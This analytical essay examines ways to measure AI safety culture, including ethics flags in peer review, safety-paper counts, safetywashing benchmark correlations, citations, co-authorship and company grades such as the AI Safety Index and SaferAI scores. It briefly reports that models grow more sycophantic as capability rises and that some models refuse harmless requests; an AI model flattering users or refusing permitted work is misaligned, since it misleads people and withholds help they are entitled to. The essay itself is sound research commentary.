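As with error reports in hospitals, ethics flags can become more common because reviewers report more problems, even if the papers have no more of them. The same chairs interpreted the drop in the overall rate from 4.4% to 3.8% as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but that reasoning would also imply that researchers took ethics much less seriously the following year, when the rate reached 5.5%. To tell whether the papers or the reporting changed, a conference could give one panel a random mix of papers from 2022 and 2026, with the dates removed, and ask it to flag them all by the same standard. If the panel flagged both years equally often, the change was in the reviewers or the form.

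### Disclosing earlier flags

Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Authors would confidentially state the flag's category and whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern without telling the paper's other reviewers or its area chair about the earlier review.

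The confidentiality matters because reviewers hold earlier rejections against a paper, so a single mistaken flag, if made public, could hurt a paper's chances at every later conference. In a randomised trial with 133 novice reviewers, *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) found that those told that another venue had rejected a paper scored it 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports that researchers worry about this bias.

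The proposal has other drawbacks. Conferences would need more ethics reviewers, and many of the flags would be unfounded. Authors would have a reason to hide flags, and NeurIPS and ICML could not easily catch those who did, because these conferences publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. ICLR's records are public, so an auditor could partly check disclosure by finding flagged ICLR papers that were resubmitted and counting how many disclosed the flag.

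If authors disclosed earlier ethics flags when they resubmitted papers, an independent reviewer could check whether they had made a relevant change to their methods or procedures. The share of papers with well-founded flags that contain such a confirmed change would be a more useful indicator than the flag rate. Suppose authors disclose flags on 400 papers. Ethics reviewers dismiss 140 as unfounded and decide that 60 needed only a clearer explanation. If 50 of the remaining 200 papers contain a confirmed change, the indicator is 25%. Rewriting the limitations section would not raise it. Authors could still make a token change, so the reviewer would have to judge whether the change addressed the concern.

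The indicator would still miss abandoned projects and papers that authors post online without resubmitting. Nishi and colleagues also recommend an ethics review before the full submission, while authors can still change how they collect data or design experiments. An early review would leave a record of projects that never became papers, but it would add work for everyone and slow down harmless research.

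A conference could test whether disclosure changes behaviour by requiring it for a random half of resubmissions. ICML randomised its rules on language models in a similar way in 2026. Authors would need to know well before the deadline which rule applied to them, so that they had time to change the research.

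## Counts of safety papers, citations and co-authors

Safety papers made up 0.5% of the papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted in 2020 (34 papers) and 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers). Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro published these figures in *Whose Safety?* in November 2026, after classifying 69,290 papers. The conferences nearly tripled in size between 2020 and 2025, but if safety's share had not changed, they would have accepted only about 99 safety papers in 2025.

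A research paper takes much more work than an impact statement, so a count of safety papers is harder to inflate. But it measures how many people study safety, and that number can rise without other researchers becoming more careful.

### How a language model counted the papers

A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It put unclear cases in safety or ethics. A second version of the model, given more detailed instructions, then checked the 3,172 candidate safety papers and removed those in which safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182.

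Silva and Oduro checked samples with a model from another developer. At the first stage, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases. At the second, they agreed on whether the topic was central enough in 85% of cases, but much of that could be chance because most papers passed (the chance-corrected figure was 0.46, where 1 is perfect). One of the researchers then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original model in only 12 of 30 cases at the first stage but 29 of 34 at the second. Nobody checked papers that both models might have got wrong. Classification errors make the count for any one year uncertain, but the error rate would need to have changed enormously since 2020 to explain a 13-fold rise in share.

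Safety research here means work on aligning or interpreting highly capable AI systems, or securing them against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, counts if it gives general insight, even if it uses a toy model. Work on making an ordinary image classifier more reliable does not count.

The topics of safety papers have changed as their number has grown. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, even as it rose from 19 papers to about 417. Research on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. The early percentages are rough, since 18% of 34 papers is only six. Silva and Oduro link the shift to the spread of chat models, which gave researchers something new to attack and defend. Only 28 papers in six years were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous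 capabilities or biological risks, although such risks feature heavily in the public case for AI safety.

### What the definition leaves out

Silva and Oduro chose their definition of safety because it resembles the one in AI companies' safety frameworks, but they object to it. They argue that it treats catastrophic risks as safety problems but racial discrimination as a lesser matter of ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. About 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

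Some of this follows from the classification rules, which sent most research on social bias to the ethics class. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, so they also recorded the vocabulary of each abstract regardless of its class. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in safety terms. Their most persuasive examples are papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These measures are meant to make models safer, but the researchers still presented the harm as an ethics problem.

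Separating safety papers from ethics papers is a reasonable way to organise a database, because a combined total could hide the neglect of either one. But it makes the safety count a poor measure of how much researchers care about harm in general, since the count excludes work such as checking hiring software for discrimination. Safety and ethics papers together rose from 5.1% of accepted papers in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025, a factor of about 2.4, compared with 13 for safety papers alone.

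### Why other counts disagree

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used a similar method on 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety papers made up 0.7% of the total in 2020, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. The result is close to Silva and Oduro's, but both projects used DeepSeek models, which may make the same mistakes.

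Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) searched conference papers for keywords related to "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety. Papers with these keywords made up about 8% of the total at each of four general conferences in 2025, a share the report describes as flat since 2019.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used a very broad definition of safety and looked far beyond the leading conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. The annual number roughly quadrupled, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research.

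| Count | What it includes | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whose Safety?* | Risks from highly capable AI; interpretability | Papers at ten conferences | 0.5% (2020) to 6.4% (2025) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Similar | Papers at three conferences | 0.7% (2020) to 8.3% (2026) |
| Stanford HAI | Safety, fairness, privacy, transparency | Papers at each of four conferences | About 8%, flat since 2019 |
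| ETO | Anything commonly linked to AI safety | AI articles with English abstracts | About 2% (2018–2023) |

These counts could be used to argue either that the field had been transformed (first row) or that nothing had changed (third row). Even counts of safety papers differ. From 2024 to 2025, papers on security and safety rose by 23% in Stanford HAI's count, whereas safety papers rose by 121% in Silva and Oduro's. The gap may arise partly because a fixed list of keywords misses new terms, such as "jailbreak", but the two counts also cover different conferences.

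The definition of safety affects the count even when researchers look at the same papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted robustness and explainability as safety. Their safety papers included 1,882 that were also in Silva and Oduro's data, and Silva and Oduro's model labelled only 27% of those as safety.

Growth in the total number of AI papers can also change the trend in safety's share of them. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported Georgetown figures for 2017 to 2021, when 5% of AI papers by American authors were about safety, compared with 1% in China. Suppose each country publishes 100,000 papers at those rates, so the combined share is 3%. If China's output then triples, the combined share falls to 2%, even though the share within each country stays the same.

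National counts can also change sharply without an obvious reason. Stanford HAI reports that the number of responsible AI papers from the United States halved from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812. It considers this consistent with China's lead in AI research overall. Such a large one-year fall in the US count seems more likely to reflect a change in how affiliations were recorded than a loss of interest among American researchers.

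### Specialists and everyone else

Even when safety papers make up 8.3% of the field, counting them does not show what researchers do in the other 92%. The count could rise because universities train more safety specialists, other researchers switch topics, or authors describe familiar work in new terms. None of these changes requires researchers outside safety, such as those training image generators, to test their models.

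Some evidence suggests that interest has spread beyond dedicated safety groups. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found a detectable link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder in five of its nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of 954 (16%) from 2026. The search missed about a tenth of affiliations, too few to explain the drop. But the newcomers may have chosen the topic because it is easy to publish on, since attacking an existing chatbot costs much less than training a new one.

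To tell whether researchers who start publishing on safety have become more careful or have only found a new topic, one could take those whose first safety paper appeared in 2025 and compare their other papers from before and after it. If they had become more careful, they should run more safety tests in their ordinary work than similar colleagues do. Otherwise, their other papers should look the same as before.

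A larger specialist field could even make other researchers less careful, if they assume that specialists will find the problems. The 990 papers that Silva and Oduro dropped may be more informative on this question than the 2,182 they kept. Safety was a minor topic in the dropped papers, and some may come from people who mainly work on something else but still tested for harm.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

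A paper can count as safety research without making AI any safer than it would have become anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models score well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety. Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers, had earlier used the word for organisations that overstate their commitment to safety.

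The team used 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability in subjects such as mathematics and common sense. They combined the test results into a single capability score, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models (about 71% of it). They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour.

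| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
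| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

QuALITY and GPQA are in the table because researchers use them in experiments on how people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first five benchmarks correlate with capability at least as strongly as those tests correlate with each other.

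Those benchmarks are still relevant to safety, since a chatbot that avoids common misconceptions is safer to ask about medicine. But a company could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, without giving safety any more priority than before. Sycophancy tended to get worse as models became more capable, so a company that reduces it has probably made a deliberate effort. Improvements are therefore better evidence of safety culture when they run against the usual effect of greater capability.

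The way researchers score a test can also determine the result. Ren and colleagues studied calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the same questions, scores from one common calibration formula had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while scores from another had a correlation of 0.20.

With only 26 models, the estimates are imprecise. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.90 for MT-Bench (estimated at 0.79) and from about −0.07 to 0.64 for Discrim-Eval (estimated at 0.33). Small samples can be badly misleading. When *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested AI agents, the correlation between one safety measure and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. The paper also found that under one benchmark's scoring rule, giving the same answer every time would beat five of 21 real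 models.

The most extensive later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), supports much of the original concern. It covered 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Models' rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to their rankings on capability benchmarks than to their rankings on other benchmarks with the same label. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models tended to do worse.

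Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, correlated more closely with reasoning than with other measures of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just reason badly.

Desai and colleagues caution that safety benchmarks may disagree because words like "bias" cover several different things, rather than because the tests are bad. Some benchmarks did measure what their names suggest. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests were clearly distinct from those for refusing harmless ones, and models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other.

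Paper counts don't reflect any of this. Silva and Oduro found 398 papers on alignment training, but nobody has checked how many of them demonstrate success on a benchmark that mostly measures capability.

### What citations add

Citations seem to offer a way to weigh papers by their influence. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of a paper's four authors was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

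| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| All five companies | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| All six universities | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

No university averaged more than 30 citations per paper. These figures cover all generative AI research. The pattern was similar for safety and reliability alone, where Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had more citations than any of the universities. Safety and reliability also made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). With the lower totals in the study's appendix, the shares would be 20% and 14%.

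A single missing paper can change such totals substantially. The data left out the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

That paper also illustrates why a citation may mean little. Researchers might cite it because they study how to make models safer, want a more helpful chatbot, or happen to use a model trained this way in their experiments. Other citations are perfunctory. Researchers may cite four safety papers in an introduction to support the claim that language models can cause harm, although they would have run the same experiments without reading them. ETO found that safety-related articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. This suggests that people notice safety research, but not that they work differently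 because of it.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* credits Google DeepMind with 107 safety papers if one co-author from the company is enough, but 42 if its researchers must have led the work. Companies can also do safety research without publishing it. Strauss and colleagues saw signs of a general decline in publishing between 2023 and 2024, which was especially steep at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that the company may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. A drop in its safety papers could therefore reflect more secrecy, less safety research or both.

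In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to allow for this by asking what companies gain from each kind of research. They found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving human feedback, which also makes products more useful. The companies had published almost nothing in three areas where Delaney and colleagues expected commercial incentives to stay weak: building small examples of misaligned models (one paper), designs that are safe from the start (two) and interactions between AI systems (none). Papers in areas like these are better evidence that a company values safety for its own sake than papers on human feedback are, but the list of neglected areas needs regular updating.

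### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know how far safety researchers and ethics researchers form separate communities. They preferred to study co-authorship rather than citations, because writing a paper together shows direct engagement with another person's research. They considered citations a noisier sign of whether anyone had absorbed the ideas.

Researchers used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers, and mapped the co-authorship ties between the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Their main measure was the share of ties that connect two authors from the same group, which was 83.1%. It would have been about 51% if people had chosen co-authors without regard to group.

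The divide is real, but the 83.1% figure probably overstates it. About half of the 4,564 authors were mixed. The study reports within-camp shares of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, which match the overall figure exactly if there are only two groups. The calculation therefore seems to leave out the mixed authors or assign each of them to one camp, although they are the most likely to connect the two.

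Roytburg and Miller found a smaller separation with a second measure. Of all pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected by a chain of no more than five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. They also warn that the connection between the camps depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between them. But the figure was 53% with shuffled labels, so this is mostly how co-author networks look in general.

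Co-authorship takes more commitment than a citation, but counting co-authors leaves out people who learn from a paper without meeting its authors. For example, a robotics team can download a safety test and run it without their help. The study also compared two groups that both work on harm, so it can't show whether either has influenced the rest of machine learning. To find out, researchers would have to map ties between safety specialists and people who publish on other subjects.

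### A measure of adoption

A more direct measure would be the share of papers outside the safety field that run a safety test or use a safety method, rather than only citing one. The denominator should include only papers for which a safety test makes sense, such as those that train, adapt or release a general-purpose model or an agent. Unlike the conduct coding scheme proposed earlier for impact statements, this measure excludes papers by safety specialists, which would raise the rate just by becoming more common.

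In this invented example, two conferences start out the same and each accepts 1,000 papers a year.

| | Both, first year | Conference A, five years later | Conference B, five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Other papers for which a test makes sense | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, cite a safety paper | 40 (20%) | 150 (50%) | 90 (30%) |
| Of these, run a safety test or use a safety method | 10 (5%) | 18 (6%) | 75 (25%) |

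Conference A has improved far more than Conference B by the usual counts. Its safety papers have increased fivefold, and half of the other relevant papers now cite one. But its adoption rate has gone from 5% to 6%, which could easily be chance with so few papers. At Conference B, the share of other authors who check their work for harm has grown fivefold, with no increase in safety papers.

Language models make this practical on a large scale. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) used one to record how well 56,800 conference papers documented their work, and checked its labels against hand-coded papers. Excluding theoretical papers left 52,328. To measure adoption, a model would need to read the methods and results, because a test that is incidental to a paper may not appear in the abstract.

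False positives are the main technical risk, because adoption may be rare. If the software wrongly marks 3% of non-adopters as adopters, a true rate of 3% will look like about 6%. Rare positives are quick to check, however. At Conference A, someone would need to read only 18 papers to check them all, plus a random sample of the rest to look for adopters the software missed.

Coders would also need rules for difficult cases. Training with human feedback began as a safety technique, but a team may use it only to make a chatbot more helpful. A method should therefore count only if the authors report its effect on some kind of harm. Tests for harm to particular groups should count too, so that the measure does not repeat the omission Silva and Oduro describe. Benchmarks that mostly track capability should count only if the authors compare models of similar ability.

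If conferences rewarded authors for adopting safety tests, many would run only the easiest accepted test, so coders should record what the authors changed because of the result, as in the coding scheme for conduct. Independent testers could then try to misuse the models released by authors who had adopted the tests and by those who had not. If both groups' models failed equally often, the adoption rate would be a weak sign of safer work.

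## The AI Safety Index and other grades for company policies

Paper counts give little information about frontier AI companies, so several organisations grade the companies directly. These organisations read safety frameworks, test reports and news stories, then assign letter grades or percentages. The results are easy to compare, but the companies wrote much of the evidence, so a company can sometimes raise its grade by publishing a better document.

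### How the index works

The broadest of these grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The staff then gave the evidence and survey answers to seven outside experts on machine learning and AI policy.

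Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company one letter per domain. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure and another on how it treats employees who complain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for three of the domains.

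| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
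| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. It was the weakest domain.

Small differences between grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had graded OpenAI a whole letter higher, its overall score would have risen by about 0.04, enough for a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how closely the reviewers agreed. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is much too large to depend on one reviewer.

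### Policies, procedures and conduct

A company has to change what it does to improve on some of the 37 indicators, but only has to publish or sign something to improve on others. The table's grouping is rough because several indicators could fit in more than one row.

| What reviewers assess | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stated policies and positions | About 13 | All four indicators on safety frameworks; whistleblowing policies; signing the EU's code of practice |
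| Procedures that companies report | About 11 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; monitoring of models used inside the company; rewards for finding flaws |
| Conduct and results that outsiders can observe | About 13 | Safety incidents; military contracts; lobbying; scores on safety benchmarks |

Stated policies affect the overall grade more than this count suggests, because they make up all of one domain and most of another. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, stated policies would determine about 42% of the overall grade, reported procedures 28% and observable conduct 30%.

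The third row is also weaker evidence of safety culture than it looks. Four of its indicators are sets of benchmark scores, and many safety benchmarks mostly track a model's general ability. Another three record disclosures, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The remaining six or so concern choices a company makes when safety may conflict with other goals: its response to incidents, military work, safety research, support for outside researchers, treatment of staff who raise concerns, and lobbying.

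Conduct can contradict policy. Meta's whistleblowing policy got reasonable marks, for example, but reviewers criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on documentable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. The index has an entry for culture in its safety frameworks domain, but the evidence there consists of reporting procedures, changes to commitments and lists of safety teams, all of which a company with a poor culture could have.

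One of the index's main findings is that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, because their leaders' reassuring statements conflict with how the companies do business and lobby. If so, reviewers should have given policies much less weight than conduct, but the institute let each reviewer decide how to weight them.

### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

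SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, uses a narrower and more systematic method. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria and ignored everything else the companies had published. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. For each criterion, a framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and vague wording such as "may consider" is supposed to lower the score.

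Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because SaferAI compares the companies' risk management with that of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop theirs. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting measures that others already have.

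The three criteria for culture are whether the framework expresses a strong commitment to managing risk ("tone from the top"), whether it includes measures that build a risk culture, such as training and safety drills, and whether it sets out whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture of speaking up. Culture makes up 10% of the governance score and therefore 2.5% of the total.

SaferAI's scores for speaking up reflect what companies put in their frameworks, not how safe employees feel to speak up. Anthropic and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, got 90%. OpenAI got 25%, although it has published a separate whistleblowing policy, and Google DeepMind got 0%, although it described its policy to the Future of Life Institute in the survey. Both low scores followed SaferAI's rules, because the two companies' frameworks contained little or nothing on the subject.

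SaferAI's scores are easier to check than the index's grades because SaferAI publishes its reasoning, with quotations, for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

### What earned xAI its culture score

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 58% for culture, second only to Anthropic's 63%. This score depends on a handful of sentences in its framework of August 2025.

xAI got 50% for tone from the top because it wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models" and named dangers such as losing control of AI. It got another 50% for risk culture, for the possible staff survey mentioned earlier. That seems generous under a method that is meant to penalise discretionary wording. Whistleblower protections, including for staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety, earned 75%. California now requires large developers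 to protect such employees anyway.

A competent lawyer could write all of this quickly. Yet culture accounted for more than a third of xAI's governance score of 16%, because the company scored so poorly on areas such as audits and board oversight.

The index's reviewers considered the same framework and gave it a D. They also found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. The two assessments are compatible because SaferAI scored xAI's written framework, while the index's reviewers looked for signs that anyone was doing safety work.

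But the lack of evidence is not conclusive either, because much of the index's information about other companies' safety teams came from its survey, and in 2026 xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition. A count of xAI's safety staff would be more informative than either grade.

xAI's behaviour in the summer of 2025 is better evidence than the sentences. In July it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's test results, although it had promised to share such results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyber capabilities in xAI's draft framework. The final version, which xAI published the next month, no longer contained those thresholds. SaferAI reports all of this in its paper, but its culture score leaves it out because the method considers only the text of the framework.

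### Weakened pledges to pause

Some frameworks used to include a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the company could not make it safe enough. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Keeping such a promise could cost a company a lot, so the promise should be a more informative sign of safety culture than most of a framework's contents.

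Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the clearest case:

- **Version 2.2 (May 2025).** Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. There was already an exception. If a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.
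- **Version 3 (February 2026).** Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally and published a long explanation of why.
- **Version 3.2 (April 2026).** Anthropic lists its own plans separately from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It can justify going ahead with a model partly by comparing the model's risks with those of competitors' models. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

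The new policy is stricter in some respects. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and an outside expert must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. The index also credits Anthropic with a new promise to have outsiders review, roughly once a year, whether it followed its own procedures, but SaferAI had already found that promise in version 2.2.

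One of the index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That is plausible as a description of its effect on other companies. Its implications for Anthropic's own culture are less clear, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have paused under the old wording. The revision was a substantive loss if Anthropic would have paused. Otherwise, the new text describes the company's conduct more accurately, even though it would deserve a lower score.

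A company reveals more by withdrawing a pledge than by making one. It can easily promise to pause while the dangerous capability seems years away, but withdrawing the promise attracts criticism. It therefore has little reason to withdraw the promise unless it thinks the promise might soon apply.

The law may be another reason. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer might recommend promising less, whatever the company intends to do. The threat of fines should make the remaining promises more reliable, but it also discourages companies from making ambitious ones.

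Google DeepMind's revisions got much less explanation. SaferAI compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework and lowered several scores because of changes like these:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Acceleration "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Acceleration "from historical rates" |
| Updating the safety case, the written argument that a model is safe | It "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
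| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" |

An outsider could have tested Google DeepMind's old threshold against data on research speed, whereas the new one leaves the company to decide what counts. Its internal practice may have stayed the same or even improved, but outsiders lost a way to check. SaferAI suggests that companies publish a list of changes with reasons, which would at least let readers tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment.

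In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said that developers should be able to slow down or halt work on frontier models if necessary, and the head of Google DeepMind has spoken in favour of a pause. All three would stop only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, did so at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. This condition is defensible, since a company that pauses alone might hand the lead to a less careful one. But these statements are weak evidence of safety culture because they don't commit any company to act first.

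The weaker pledges hardly affected the overall grades. Anthropic got a C+ in the Winter 2025 edition, before it withdrew its pledge, and again in Summer 2026.

### The White House commitments

A different approach is to look for evidence that companies kept promises they had already made. In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it). Apple joined them in 2024.

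*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 52%.

A low score on this rubric may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but published nothing about it. For example, scores for protecting model weights averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. It is hard to believe that 11 large technology companies had no security for their models. Companies seldom publish details of their security, partly because doing so could help attackers. Apple also had a year less than the first signatories to produce evidence.

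Even so, the rubric tests behaviour better than a score for the promises themselves would, because OpenAI could not have got 83% just by signing them. The rubric's weakness is that the commitments were vague, so Wang's team had to decide what counted as keeping them. The team recommends that companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet each commitment.

Some promises in safety frameworks are now specific enough to audit in the way proposed earlier for promises in research papers. Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months, and Meta has promised a report with each frontier model it releases.

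Suppose a company makes 20 promises, eight of which outsiders can check, and an auditor finds a year later that it has kept six of those eight, or 75%. The auditor should also publish the total number of promises and the number outsiders can check. Otherwise, the company could reach 100% unnoticed by deleting the two promises it had broken.

### Who does the grading

The Future of Life Institute's own position on AI policy directly affects the index. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This indicator measures agreement with a campaign, and a company could have an excellent safety culture and still disagree with it.

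Some reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which advocates AI regulation. David Krueger, a machine learning professor and founder of the organisation Evitable, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in the Future of Life Institute's public summary. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but strong opinions about the companies don't count as a conflict.

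None of this makes the grades wrong, and people who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to study what these companies do. The institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so somebody could test for bias by giving the same evidence to a second panel, perhaps of aviation and nuclear inspectors. If the second panel ranked the companies in the same order but gave higher grades, the ranking would be fairly trustworthy and how strictly to grade would be a matter of opinion.

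SaferAI discloses a conflict of interest of its own, having helped G42 write the framework that later came third with 24%. Its agreement with the index is not independent confirmation, because the index's reviewers used SaferAI's list of criteria and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks. Any gap in SaferAI's approach therefore probably affects both.

### Chinese companies

The index includes three Chinese companies: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. None has published a safety framework, and their grades in that domain are D−, D− and F. The institute admits that a fair comparison is difficult. American companies mostly publish voluntary policies, whereas Chinese companies must follow binding rules on matters such as security assessments and the labelling of AI-generated content, and can be fined up to 5% of turnover. Chinese companies also tend to prepare for draft rules before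 they take effect.

Reviewers got a summary of Chinese law for each domain, but no instructions on how much credit to give companies for obeying it. In a measure of safety culture, legal compliance probably deserves little credit, because a company that obeys a rule under threat of a large fine may not care about the rule's purpose. The same reasoning applies to Western companies whose frameworks are now partly a response to European and Californian law.

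According to the index, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the extreme risks that these frameworks cover. This weakens a better defence of the Chinese companies, which is that the state has already dealt with the problem and a company framework would add nothing. One reviewer described leaving such risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". Mistral, a French company with no framework, also got an F, so the low grades do not depend only on how the reviewers treated China.

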